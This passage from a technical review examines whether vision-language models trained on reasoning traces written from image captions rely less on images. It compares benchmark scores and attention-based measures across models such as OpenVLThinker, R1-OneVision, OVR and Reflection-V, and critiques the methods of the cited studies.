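AVAR's traces had the opposite effect on HallusionBench, although they too are caption-bridged. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each picture, and Qwen3-235B solved the problem from the description. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, then added phrases such as "check the image again" and was told not to change any reasoning step. Luo and colleagues attribute the gains to these phrases. They did not train a student on the same traces without the phrases, so the better captions and the stronger reasoning model may explain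 the gains instead. Either way, a student can train on solutions by a model that never saw the pictures and still improve on a perception test.

The released version of Vision-R1, which was trained on caption-bridged traces and then with GRPO, also shows no loss on these two tests. Luo and colleagues report scores of 64.8 on MMStar and 51.9 on HallusionBench, both slightly above the base model's. Without scores from before GRPO, it is impossible to tell whether the traces caused a loss that reinforcement learning repaired or caused no loss at all.

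In *ReVisual-R1*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared caption-bridged data with text-only data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 examples from two caption-bridged sets, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, and two sets of text-only mathematics problems, DeepMath and OpenR1-Math. The text-only sets produced substantial gains on MathVerse, MathVision and text-only tests, while the caption-bridged sets produced small gains. A student model can therefore improve at visual mathematics without any images in its fine-tuning data.

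The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because the two kinds of problem differ greatly in difficulty. On 100 examples from Vision-R1 and DeepMath, a strong vision-language model solved 96 per cent of the Vision-R1 problems, using an average of 821 tokens, and 75 per cent of the DeepMath problems, using about 8,200. Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the problems in existing visual datasets are too easy to teach models advanced reasoning. They ran no perception tests in this experiment.

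### Conflicting HallusionBench scores for OpenVLThinker

Published scores disagree on whether the finished OpenVLThinker is better or worse than its base model on HallusionBench. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, the paper that introduced a model called Reflection-V, put it 7.2 points below. Luo and colleagues put it 2.3 points above, and Deng and colleagues themselves report a gain of 1.6. The two outside teams have five models in common:

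| Model | HallusionBench, Jian and colleagues | HallusionBench, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 41.7 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 42.3 | 53.0 |

Jian and colleagues' scores are lower for every model, by 1 to 4 points for four of them and by 10.7 points for OpenVLThinker. A general difference in method could explain the small gaps but not the large one.

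Jian and colleagues list OpenVLThinker at 70.2 on MathVista, while Luo and colleagues list 72.3, which matches the score in the later version of Deng and colleagues' paper. The scores most likely differ because the teams tested different models with the same name. For the first version of *OpenVLThinker*, from March 2025, the developers used a smaller captioning model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and a different reasoning model (a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) than for the later one.

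Differences in metrics and prompts may also contribute. Jian and colleagues call their metric aAcc, the share of individual questions answered correctly. But an aAcc of 49.5 on yes-or-no questions would mean that the base model did no better than chance, so the figure is more likely a combined score that includes stricter measures of consistency. Their prompt asks for the final answer in a box, whereas a published OpenVLThinker response gives it between answer tags, so a strict scoring program might reject it. Luo and colleagues give neither their metric nor their test prompt.

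Neither score isolates the effect of traces written from captions, because the finished model was also trained with GRPO and, in the later version, on traces from a model with image input. The results for R1-OneVision are more consistent. Both teams found that the released model scored lower than the base model, by 7.8 and 4.7 points.

### Losses on perception tests and use of the image

If a student model reasoned better but used images less, its perception scores should fall while its mathematics scores held up. Training on R1-OneVision data seems to produce this pattern. On MMStar, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 62.1 to 54.9 per cent after this training. MMStar is a good test of image use because Ye and colleagues found that the 3B version did no better than chance on it without the images. If the same is true of the 7B version, and chance is about 27 per cent, then its whole advantage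 over guessing came from the images, and the training removed about a fifth of that advantage.

The rest of the R1-OneVision results fit this reading poorly. The largest fall, 8.2 points, was on MMMU, which depends heavily on knowledge. Scores fell by 4.9 points on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, and by only 1.4 on the vision-only version of MathVerse, where a student that ignored the image would not know the question. Training on OpenVLThinker data lowered the MMStar score by 3.4 points and raised the HallusionBench score by the same amount, so scores on the two perception tests do not always move together.

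Lower accuracy can also result from a student misreading a picture rather than ignoring it. None of these comparisons included a test with the pictures removed or swapped, which could help distinguish the two causes.

### Other explanations for the losses

Damaged answer formatting could explain some of the VLAA-Thinking results. Fine-tuning before GRPO hurt the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B more than the version without instruction tuning, and Chen, Tu and colleagues suggest that it weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. However, they trained and tested their models with the same system prompt, which specified the answer format. Their version of GRPO also gave no reward to a response without a readable answer, so it should have corrected a problem that was only in the formatting. The models fine-tuned before GRPO still scored far below those trained with GRPO alone.

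Overlong output is harder to rule out. Chen, Tu and colleagues limited test responses to 800 tokens, and a student still checking its work at that point would get no credit. They did not report how many responses reached the limit. The models trained only with GRPO wrote the shortest responses in training, so the limit would have affected them least. Length can't fully explain such losses, since Deng and colleagues chose the shortest correct traces and still saw accuracy fall after the first round. Length may also be one reason a student comes to use the image less. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, found that models rely less on the image and hallucinate more as their responses grow longer.

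Poor data is the best-supported alternative explanation, because results differ so much between datasets made in the same general way. *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) varied only the source of the pictures and questions, using one vision-language model to write all the solutions and one prompt for all the tests. Average accuracy ranged from 36.0 to 40.1 per cent across six sources.

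Bansal and colleagues also tried several changes to the traces that might improve perception. Beginning each trace with a caption of the picture worked best, raising average accuracy by a relative 3.3 per cent. This fits the dilution argument, because a caption adds image-dependent tokens, which are scarce in an ordinary trace. However, higher accuracy does not establish that the students used the pictures more.

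Forgetting would explain why scores fell with more training and why they fell on MMMU as well as on the perception tests. Chen, Tu and colleagues trained for 190 steps on the 25,000 traces and 985 on the full set. But fine-tuning on long text does not always lower scores, since the text-only traces in *ReVisual-R1* improved visual mathematics. Students may also forget how to use visual tokens, which would itself reduce their reliance on images. Testing them on knowledge questions without pictures would help distinguish this from broader forgetting, because a student that had forgotten only how to use pictures should still answer those questions as well as before.

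## Attention to the image as reasoning grows longer

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a student model misread the image or barely used it, so several teams have measured how much models rely on the image at each point in a long solution. They all find that reliance declines as the solution goes on, and some call this decline *visual forgetting*. It happens in base models too, so training on reasoning traces written from captions can't be the only cause. It is still unclear whether such training makes the decline worse or whether any model that writes at length would show the same decline.

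### Two measures of reliance on the image

In the work that produced their model Reflection-V, Jian and colleagues link the decline to traces written from captions more directly than anyone else. They call checking a solution against the image, rather than rereading one's own text, *visual reflection*, and they think a trace written from a caption can't teach it.

Their first measure is the average attention weight per visual token. When the model writes its nth token, each layer h gives a weight a to each visual token j, and

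Attn(n) = (sum of a over all layers and visual tokens) / (number of those weights above zero)

Multiplying this average by the number of visual tokens gives the share of attention that falls on the whole picture.

The second measure is a form of visual dependence. The team takes the solution as written so far and computes the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the visual tokens present (p) and once without them (q). The difference is the Hellinger distance,

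H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where i runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

In the triangle problem from the first section, suppose the student is about to write the length of AB. It gives "13" a probability of 0.9 with the picture and 0.12 without it, and the remaining probability goes to one other number. The distance is 0.61. A few lines later, when completing "169 − 144 =", it gives "25" a probability of 0.99 with the picture and 0.97 without it. The distance is only 0.05, because the answer follows from the text. Average dependence on the image therefore falls as a solution moves from reading to calculating, even in a model that reads every picture correctly.

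On MMMU, Jian and colleagues found that attention to the image dropped to 20–30 per cent of its starting level after roughly 300 tokens, and dependence on the image also fell sharply. OpenVLThinker was below its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on both measures. On three more benchmarks, they tracked last-layer attention for 500 tokens. It fell below 10 per cent of its starting level in the comparison models, including the base model. Reflection-V, whose reinforcement learning included a reward for sustained attention, kept 30–40 per cent.

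### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Attention per visual token falls as text accumulates even if nothing else changes. At each step, the model gives every earlier token k a score s, and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Each new token adds a term to the softmax denominator, so every existing token's attention weight shrinks even if its score stays the same.

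Suppose a picture takes up 400 visual tokens and the question 50 text tokens, and each text token gets eight times the weight of a visual token. At the start, the picture has a total weight of 400 and the text has 50 × 8 = 400, so the picture gets half of the attention. After 300 more text tokens, the text has a weight of 350 × 8 = 2,800, and the picture gets 400 / 3,200, or one eighth, of the attention. The picture's share has dropped to 25 per cent of its starting level, in the middle of the range that Jian and colleagues report, although the model scores each visual token the same as before.

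I chose the factor of eight to produce that result, so the example shows only that arithmetic could account for the fall. If text and visual tokens drew equal weight, attention would drop only to 60 per cent. Many language models also put a large weight on the first token of the input, whatever it is. If that token drew as much weight as the picture and question together, attention in the example would drop to 40 per cent instead of 25. Determining whether arithmetic does explain the fall would require the raw scores, which the paper doesn't report.

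Attention weights on the visual tokens also don't measure the picture's indirect influence on the answer. When the model writes "AB = 13", it computes vectors for those tokens while attending to the picture. Later steps can use what the model read by attending to those vectors instead of the visual tokens.

The Hellinger distance compares output probabilities, so it doesn't shrink automatically as text accumulates. A different harmless explanation for its decline is that the text by then contains what the model needed from the image.

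### OpenVLThinker and its base model

Dilution by text can't easily explain why OpenVLThinker fell below its base model, because Jian and colleagues compared the two after the same number of generated tokens. At the 300th token, both contexts contain the same image and the same amount of generated text. The gap between the models is therefore better evidence of a change in the model than the fall within either curve.

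However, the two models may be at different stages of their solutions by the 300th token. *OpenVLThinker* reports that the model wrote longer solutions than its base model after every round of training, so the base model may be stating its answer while OpenVLThinker is still rechecking its algebra. The averages may also cover different questions. If the base model finishes most questions in 200 tokens, its average at 300 covers only the questions on which it wrote more. The paper does not describe matching the questions at each position.

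OpenVLThinker is also an imperfect example of a model trained on reasoning traces written from captions. Deng and colleagues used such traces only in the first round and restarted from the base model each round, so the finished model never trained on them directly. It could have inherited their style, since the first round's model learned from them and then wrote traces for the next round, but GRPO training between those two steps may have changed that style.

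Jian and colleagues measured only the base model and the finished one, so their comparison can't support their conclusion that reinforcement learning strengthens the reliance on earlier text. The gap between the two models could come from the inherited style, the later traces, GRPO or some combination.

Deng and colleagues' first round offers some evidence about length. Fine-tuning on the full caption-bridged traces lowered accuracy on MathVista from 68.5 to 57.5 per cent. Discarding traces of more than 500 words raised it only to 58.7. Cutting the traces off at overused phrases such as "Wait", while keeping the final answer, raised it to 63.4, recovering more than half of the loss with the same captions and reasoning model.

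The team attributes the repetition partly to the captions, which left out information from the pictures. A text-only solver can't check the picture for a missing detail, so it goes over the same description again. Captions can therefore make the traces longer, so length and captions are not entirely competing explanations.

### Exchanging one kind of trace for another

Jian and colleagues built traces with visual reflection by having a text-only reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generate questions for a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The vision model first writes a partial solution. QwQ-32B then generates a question about one detail of the picture, and the vision model responds with a short description. In the triangle problem, the question might be where D lies on the base. QwQ-32B then tries to solve the problem from everything gathered so far. If its answer is wrong, the team discards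 the attempt and the models begin another round.

The team dropped every problem that QwQ-32B solved after a single exchange, because those traces include no second look at the image. A language model then joined the pieces of each remaining trace into continuous text, using phrases such as "Let's check the image again". There were about 3,200 source problems. A text-only model still does much of the reasoning in these traces, but it can obtain a detail that the first description missed.

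Jian and colleagues then replaced these interactive traces with caption-based ones from the same source data and repeated the training. The table compares the results with the base model and with a version trained without the cold start. M3CoT is a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about science and everyday knowledge.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | M3CoT |
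|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 68.2 | 54.3 | 36.9 | 60.5 |
| GRPO without a cold start | 29.0 | 70.4 | 58.8 | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Caption-based traces, then GRPO | 29.3 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 38.0 | 66.3 |
| Interactive traces, then GRPO | 33.9 | 73.3 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 71.1 |

Using caption-based traces instead of interactive ones lowered MathVision from 33.9 to 29.3 and MMMU from 61.3 to 58.4. Both scores are still above the base model's and very close to those of the model without a cold start. Across the five benchmarks, the caption-based version averages 52.2 and the version without a cold start 52.6. With the 3B model, the two averages are within 0.1 point. The interactive traces clearly helped, but there is little sign that the caption-based traces did harm that lasted through GRPO.

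The team interprets the result as evidence for visual reflection and argues that distillation from larger models can't explain it. But besides second looks at the image, the interactive traces contain more description of it than the other traces do, as well as partial solutions by a 72B vision model. The filter also favoured problems that one exchange could not resolve. Any of these three differences could raise accuracy.

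Jian and colleagues report accuracy for the model trained on caption-based traces, but not its attention to the image or its dependence on it. Its weaker reliance on the image is therefore inferred from its lower accuracy. Measuring the finished model might not have settled the question, because the reward for attention during GRPO could have evened out a difference caused by the traces.

### Removing the image partway through

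Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested whether the later part of a solution needs the picture. They had QVQ-72B-Preview, a large vision-language reasoning model, solve MathVista problems normally. They then cut each solution at one of eight points, removed the picture, and had the model finish from the question and its own text. They also cleared the model's stored vectors for earlier tokens, so it could not use the indirect route described above.

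The team set aside the 30.9 per cent of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. On the rest, the model scored 43.1 per cent with the picture present throughout and 40.9 per cent when the picture was removed halfway through the reasoning. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points. By the midpoint, then, the reasoning already contained nearly all the information from the picture that affected the answer.

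Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies too much on its own text. But a model that had already copied the necessary facts correctly would also show this small loss, just as it would show low attention to the image late in a solution. The loss is a concern only if the text contains mistakes that another look at the image would have caught.

The model got more than half of these questions wrong even with the picture, so it had room to improve. If many of the errors were misreadings, and the model had gone back to check them, the picture should have added more than 2.2 points in the second half. The experiment doesn't show what kind of errors they were. It also covers only one model, without a base model for comparison, so it can't show whether training on any kind of trace made the picture matter less.

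### Longer reasoning without new training

If length alone weakens reliance on the image, making an already trained model write more should weaken it too. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues came close to testing this. They sorted a reasoning model's responses into long and short ones, averaged the model's internal vectors for each group at every layer, and took the difference between the averages. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the vectors during generation made the model write more, and subtracting it made the model write less.

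Pushing the model towards longer reasoning shifted its attention away from the picture and towards the question. The model's weights didn't change, so attention to the picture can fall without further training. However, the method doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. It alters the vectors the model uses to compute attention, so it might lower attention to the picture directly as well as by adding text.

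The team also controlled length by limiting the number of tokens and by adding the word "Wait" to prolong the reasoning. With every method, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the reasoning grew longer, and the best length was usually shorter for perception tasks than for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so reasoning evidently helps with perception until it grows too long.

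A comparison of finished models can't separate length from training, as the team's results for 7B models on 500 perception questions illustrate:

| Model | Training | Average response length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement learning only | 90.4 | 62.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement learning only | 110.4 | 63.3 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement learning only | 139.6 | 62.0 |
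| MM-R1 | Reinforcement learning only | 139.6 | 60.3 |
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 162.9 | 55.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 187.7 | 59.2 |

The two models that trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning wrote the longest responses and had the lowest accuracy. Either the training or the length of the responses could explain the lower accuracy. Length probably doesn't fully explain it, because OpenVLThinker wrote longer responses than R1-OneVision and still scored 3.5 points higher. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe their conclusions about training data as observational because they did not retrain any of the models.

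Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, made a cleaner comparison, though they measured accuracy instead of attention. They asked 14 models that were not trained as reasoning models to answer questions either directly or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning step by step lowered average accuracy by 4.8 per cent on counting objects and by 4.6 per cent on locating them, but raised it by 6.1 per cent on mathematics. The models and pictures were the same in both conditions, so an instruction to reason is enough to make perception worse. A student that has learned to reason at length before every answer could lose accuracy on perception tests simply because it reasons first, whoever wrote its traces.

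### Showing the image again

If a model relies less on the image as its reasoning grows longer, showing it the image again should help. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this on Vision-R1, R1-OneVision and VLAA-Thinker in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. Before reinforcement learning, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision had been trained on reasoning traces written from captions. VLAA-Thinker had been trained with reinforcement learning only.

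They first interrupted the models at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose through the early part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it dropped more than 2 per cent from its peak, which nearly cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

The team then had GPT-5 classify the errors in Vision-R1's full solutions. It attributed 55.2 per cent to misperceiving the image, 33.1 per cent to faulty logic and the rest to missing knowledge. Perception errors where the model had answered correctly when interrupted earlier made up 32.4 per cent. This is apparently a share of all errors, since the paper reports elsewhere that most perception errors were recoverable in this way.

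That figure overstates how often a model read the image correctly and then lost that information. The team counted an error as recoverable if any of several early answers was right, a criterion they acknowledge is loose. Four independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68 per cent of the time. Successive answers from one solution aren't independent, so lucky hits are less frequent than that, but they still occur.

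In their main test, which they call *visual replay*, Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four roughly evenly spaced points in the reasoning. In another version, they inserted only a sentence such as "I need to see the image". The table gives accuracy for two of the models on four benchmarks.

| Model and condition | WeMath | Geometry3K | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker, normal | 41.5 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
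| VLAA-Thinker, sentence only | 41.8 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker, picture again | 42.3 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Vision-R1, normal | 41.6 | 49.0 | 61.4 | 49.5 |
| Vision-R1, sentence only | 42.1 | 49.7 | 61.8 | 50.5 |
| Vision-R1, picture again | 42.5 | 50.5 | 62.1 | 51.8 |

Every score rose, and the picture raised scores more than the sentence did. The average gain from the picture was 1.5 points for VLAA-Thinker, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, and 1.4 for Vision-R1, which was trained on caption-bridged traces. These results don't support the idea that such traces cause extra forgetting, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question.

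The gain from showing the picture again is too small to support Tian and colleagues' claim that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning. Vision-R1 got about half of the questions in the table wrong. If 55 per cent of those errors were perceptual, they lowered its score by about 27 points, and showing the picture four more times raised it by 1.4. Most of the errors were probably misreadings that the model would repeat if shown the picture again. The model may also have been unable to make good use of a repeated picture, since it had never trained with one.

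In one MathVerse example, the share of Vision-R1's attention that went to visual tokens jumped each time the team inserted the picture or the sentence. Inserting the picture adds visual tokens, which would raise this share anyway. The sentence adds only text, so the jump after it suggests that the model could still attend to the picture late in its reasoning when prompted.

### Whether written checks are looks at the picture

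An external prompt may raise a model's attention to the image when the model's own reflective phrases don't. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning on questions from MathVista and a set of everyday photographs. They found that when a model wrote a reflective phrase unprompted, its attention to the image didn't recover. This "pseudo reflection", as they call it, resembles the false check in the invented triangle trace, but they did not link it to any kind of training data.

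Qian and colleagues also report lower attention to the picture in step-by-step reasoning than in direct answers, at every layer, but this could be because the longer text dilutes attention. Their comparison of tokens within solutions is more useful. In the middle layers, attention to the picture was weaker for words that contradicted it than for words that matched it. Earlier text dilutes attention almost equally for two words in the same sentence, so differences at that scale would have to come from something else. Over 70 per cent of errors followed soon after points where the model was very uncertain about its next word, often at a word like "However". A model is likely to make mistakes where it is uncertain, so low attention there could be a symptom of the difficulty instead of its cause.

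Jin and colleagues divided each solution into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model checked its reading of the picture and where it checked its reasoning. Checks on the picture declined steadily from the start, while checks on the reasoning peaked in the middle. Using equal parts makes long and short solutions comparable, but the decline could again mean only that the model reads the picture first.

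When the team covered essential parts of the pictures with mosaics, the models wrote more checks of both kinds, so at least some of the checks depended on the picture. The models still rarely declined to answer, even though the information they needed was gone.

Reflection-V seems to do better. Jian and colleagues publish an example in which its attention to the image rises sharply as it writes "Let's check the image again". A second example, about a planet's orbit, shows why attention alone isn't enough for sound reasoning. After the same phrase, the model argues that point B can't be a focus of the ellipse. It then correctly answers that the Sun is at B, but the Sun must be at a focus, so the answer contradicts the model's own argument.

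### What a length-matched comparison would need

Two models that have written the same number of tokens may be at different stages of their solutions, so matching them on length isn't enough. A better test would give the base model and the student the same picture, question and partial solution, then measure attention to the image and dependence on it at each following token. Both models would then have the same amount of text diluting their attention to the image, and neither could appear less dependent merely because it had already written down more of what the picture shows. Each model should provide half of the partial solutions, since a model may handle its own style of writing differently from another's.

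The measurements should also separate tokens that need the picture from tokens that follow from the text. In the triangle problem, calculating 169 − 144 does not require the picture, so lower dependence on it at that step is harmless. If the student depends less on the picture when it first writes the length of AB, however, it may have stopped reading the diagram. To test whether the model checks the picture later in its reasoning, a researcher could change "AB = 13" to "AB = 18" in the partial solution and see whether the model corrects the length on reaching "The figure confirms it". This change makes the picture relevant again even if the model had already taken all the information it needed from it.

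To attribute a difference to captions, a study would also have to control the training. The two students in the complete test outlined at the start would need traces of equal length, one set written from captions and the other by a model that could see the pictures. Jian and colleagues' exchange of traces comes closest to this, but they report neither the lengths of the two sets nor the attention of the model trained on captions.

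If missing details in captions make a text-only solver repeat itself, even this comparison would leave out part of the effect under study, because trimming the solver's traces to a standard length removes some of that repetition. Training a third student on the caption-bridged traces at their natural length would show how much of the effect trimming removes.

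## Comparing attention after caption-based and text-only training

Measuring attention to the image against attention to another fixed part of the input avoids one of the problems with length. Luo and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced AVAR (attention-guided visual anchoring and reflection). They compared attention to the image with attention to the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the input, such as "You are a helpful assistant". By this measure, they found no loss of attention to the image after training on caption-bridged traces. R1-OneVision, trained on such traces, stayed close to its base model, and models with a text-only cold start scored much higher than either.

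### The visual attention score

Each layer of a language model contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, which work in parallel. For a token i, a layer l and a head h, Luo and colleagues compute the ratio

VASᵢ(l, h) = (sum of attention from i to visual tokens) / (sum of attention from i to system-prompt tokens)

The *visual attention score* is the average of this ratio over all heads, all layers and a set of tokens i.

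Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and i is a single word of the question. In the first head, 0.60 of the word's attention goes to the picture and 0.05 to the system prompt, a ratio of 12. In the second head, the values are 0.30 and 0.10, a ratio of 3. The score is the average, 7.5. I chose these numbers so that the average matches the score Luo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

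One advantage of the ratio over the plain share of attention is that new text doesn't change it, because the text dilutes the weights on the image and the system prompt by the same factor.

The choice of tokens i is a bigger problem. The printed formula averages over the user's tokens, which make up the question. A model computes the vectors for the question before it writes anything, so attention from these tokens can't show whether it attends to the image again halfway through a solution. Luo and colleagues describe the score as measuring attention "during multimodal reasoning", so they may have averaged over generated tokens in practice. If they followed the printed formula, the score measures attention while the model processes the question, and it isn't evidence about the fading that Jian and colleagues measured.

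### R1-OneVision and the text-only models

Luo and colleagues computed the score for ten models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 200 questions from MathVista. Four models scored below 10: the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-OneVision, ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka. Two versions of ReVisual-R1 scored between 10 and 15. Two versions of Open Vision Reasoner (OVR) and two of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL scored above 15. R1-OneVision's scores were almost identical to the base model's at each layer, while OVR's were higher at every layer.

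The team uses the term *lazy attention localization* for the failure of image-based cold starts to raise the score. R1-OneVision's score did not fall below the base model's, as it should have if caption-bridged traces had taught the model to neglect the picture. An appendix to the paper reports the same result on MathVision questions for Vision-R1, the student model that Huang and colleagues trained on caption-bridged traces.

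The text-only models are harder to explain, because their cold starts contained no pictures to attend to. For *Open Vision Reasoner* (OVR), Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems without images. Despite the lack of images, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote phrases such as "let me visualize" or "let me see the image". Wei and colleagues call this mental imagery, and propose that the phrases became attached to real pictures once a vision-language model had learned them. Their evidence is GPT-4o's count of how often OVR's solutions contain such behaviour. The count shows that OVR writes about looking again, but it doesn't measure where the model's attention goes. By the same count, verification, the habit of checking a conclusion, transferred hardly at all from text to pictures.

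### Differences between the training runs

OVR and R1-OneVision differ in how heavily they were trained, as well as in whether their traces came from captions. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Onevision*, fine-tuned their model for one pass over 155,000 traces at a learning rate of 0.00001. Wei and colleagues trained OVR for five passes over 2 million examples at a learning rate 20 times higher. Counting repeats, OVR was trained on about 65 times as many examples, each with a larger effect on the weights. Wei and colleagues call their settings "aggressive" and consider them essential for changing the base model's established behavior. R1-OneVision's attention may have stayed near the base model's because its training was lighter.

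The other models partly fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues used 283,000 text-only examples for ReVisual-R1's cold start, and the model's score lies between those of R1-OneVision and OVR. Vision-R1 fits less well, because its attention still resembled the base model's after two passes through 200,000 traces, more than twice R1-OneVision's total.

The models were also tested at different stages of training. Luo and colleagues tested OVR and ReVisual-R1 both directly after the cold start and after reinforcement learning, but according to their list of models, they tested R1-OneVision only after reinforcement learning. By then, Yang and colleagues had trained it with GRPO on 10,000 examples from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. If attention had fallen after the caption-bridged cold start and recovered during GRPO, the result would have been the same.

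ThinkLite-VL, like MM-Eureka, went straight to reinforcement learning, so it adds nothing to the comparison of cold starts, though Luo and colleagues group it with R1-OneVision as a model trained on multimodal reasoning data. Of the ten models, only R1-OneVision was trained on reasoning traces written from captions.

For their accuracy tests, the team fine-tuned students on the R1-OneVision and OpenVLThinker data without reinforcement learning. Comparing these students' visual attention would have been cleaner, but the team does not report their visual attention scores.

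### Attention taken from the system prompt

The score can rise without any increase in attention to the picture, because the ratio also rises when attention to the system prompt falls. In the invented example, suppose the first head's attention to the system prompt falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and its attention to the question rises by the same amount. The ratio in that head becomes 20, and the score rises from 7.5 to 11.5.

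Dividing by attention to the system prompt makes the score unstable. The system prompt includes the first token of the input, which often receives a large attention weight regardless of its content. *RAVE* (2026) reviews evidence of such tokens, known as *attention sinks*. In a head where a sink in the system prompt receives half of the attention, the image can receive at most the other half, so the ratio is at most 1. Other heads must then have very high ratios to bring the average up to 7.5. The score may therefore depend mostly on heads that give the system prompt almost no attention, where tiny changes in that attention greatly change the ratio.

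Much of the difference between models' scores seems to come from the denominator, attention to the system prompt. Luo and colleagues report that the text-only models' attention to visual features is 15–20 per cent above that of R1-OneVision and ThinkLite-VL. The ratio, however, at least doubles, from close to 7.5 for R1-OneVision to above 15 for OVR. If the 20 per cent is a relative increase, it contributes a factor of 1.2, and attention to the system prompt would have to fall by about 40 per cent to account for the rest. The calculation is rough because an average of ratios doesn't split exactly into two factors. It is broadly consistent with the appendix on attention, where the text-only models gave less attention to the system prompt and more to the picture.

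The picture did gain some attention in those models, but the score is the ratio of attention on the picture to attention on the system prompt, so it can rise even when the picture loses attention. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu et al.) compared how a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model divide attention among the picture, the question and the system prompt. The reasoning model gave less attention to the picture, especially in deeper layers, and more to the question. If the picture's share in some head fell from 0.30 to 0.27 and the system prompt's fell from 0.04 to 0.02, with the question gaining both amounts, the ratio would rise from 7.5 to 13.5.

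### The correlation with accuracy

Across the ten models, the visual attention score has a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. If the models were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.84 to 0.99. But three projects each contributed two versions of a model, and the ten models fall into clusters, so the effective sample is smaller. MiMo-VL also differs from the others in using a language model that Xiaomi trained itself.

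The accuracies that Wei and colleagues report for six of the models show what the correlation rests on:

| Model | Visual attention score | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse, vision only | DynaMath, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Below 10 | 69.2 | 25.5 | 41.1 | 21.8 |
| R1-OneVision | Below 10 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 40.0 | Not given |
| ThinkLite-VL | Below 10 | 71.6 | 24.6 | 42.9 | 16.5 |
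| MM-Eureka | Below 10 | 72.6 | 28.1 | 45.4 | 23.0 |
| ReVisual-R1, final | 10 to 15 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| OVR, final | Above 15 | 72.1 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 33.5 |

Luo and colleagues measured attention on MathVista questions, where OVR scores less than 3 points above the base model and slightly below MM-Eureka. On MathVision, which consists of competition problems, OVR scores twice as high as the base model. The correlation comes mainly from benchmarks with harder mathematics.

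Better mathematical ability could produce most of that pattern without better use of images. OVR also scores much higher than its base model on MATH500, a text-only test (95.3 per cent against 67.4). Long training on text-only solutions may have separately raised accuracy and changed the attention pattern, in which case the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### Shifting attention during inference

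To test whether attention affects accuracy, Luo and colleagues altered it in three finished models without retraining them. They increased the contribution of image tokens in every layer by a factor α_img and reduced that of system-prompt tokens by a factor α_sys:

Ẑ = Z + α_img · M_img ⊙ Z − α_sys · M_sys ⊙ Z

Here Z holds the values the attention step produces, each M is a mask that picks out one kind of token, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. With α_img at 0.15 and α_sys anywhere from 0 to 0.40, accuracy rose by 1–2 per cent on MathVista, MathVision and the vision-only version of MathVerse. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the cold-start versions of ReVisual-R1 and OVR.

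This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, but the effect is far too small to explain the correlation. If the formula scales attention weights, as the paper describes, then α_sys = 0.40 multiplies the ratio by 1.15 / 0.60, or 1.92. That would raise the base model's score from 7.5 to about 14, which is within ReVisual-R1's range. ReVisual-R1 is 13 points more accurate than the base model on the same three benchmarks, but shifting the base model's attention raised its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. Changing attention in a finished model may work less well than learning the attention pattern in training.

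The range that worked also includes α_sys = 0, where the system prompt keeps its full weight. Boosting attention to the image alone may therefore be enough, which weakens the team's claim that the gain comes from redirecting redundant attention away from system tokens. It is also unclear what they changed, because Luo and colleagues give a different formula in their conference slides. That formula adds a constant to the image's attention scores before the softmax, which takes weight from all other tokens and keeps the total at 1. The formula in the paper changes the total, and therefore the size of the vectors that the next layer receives.

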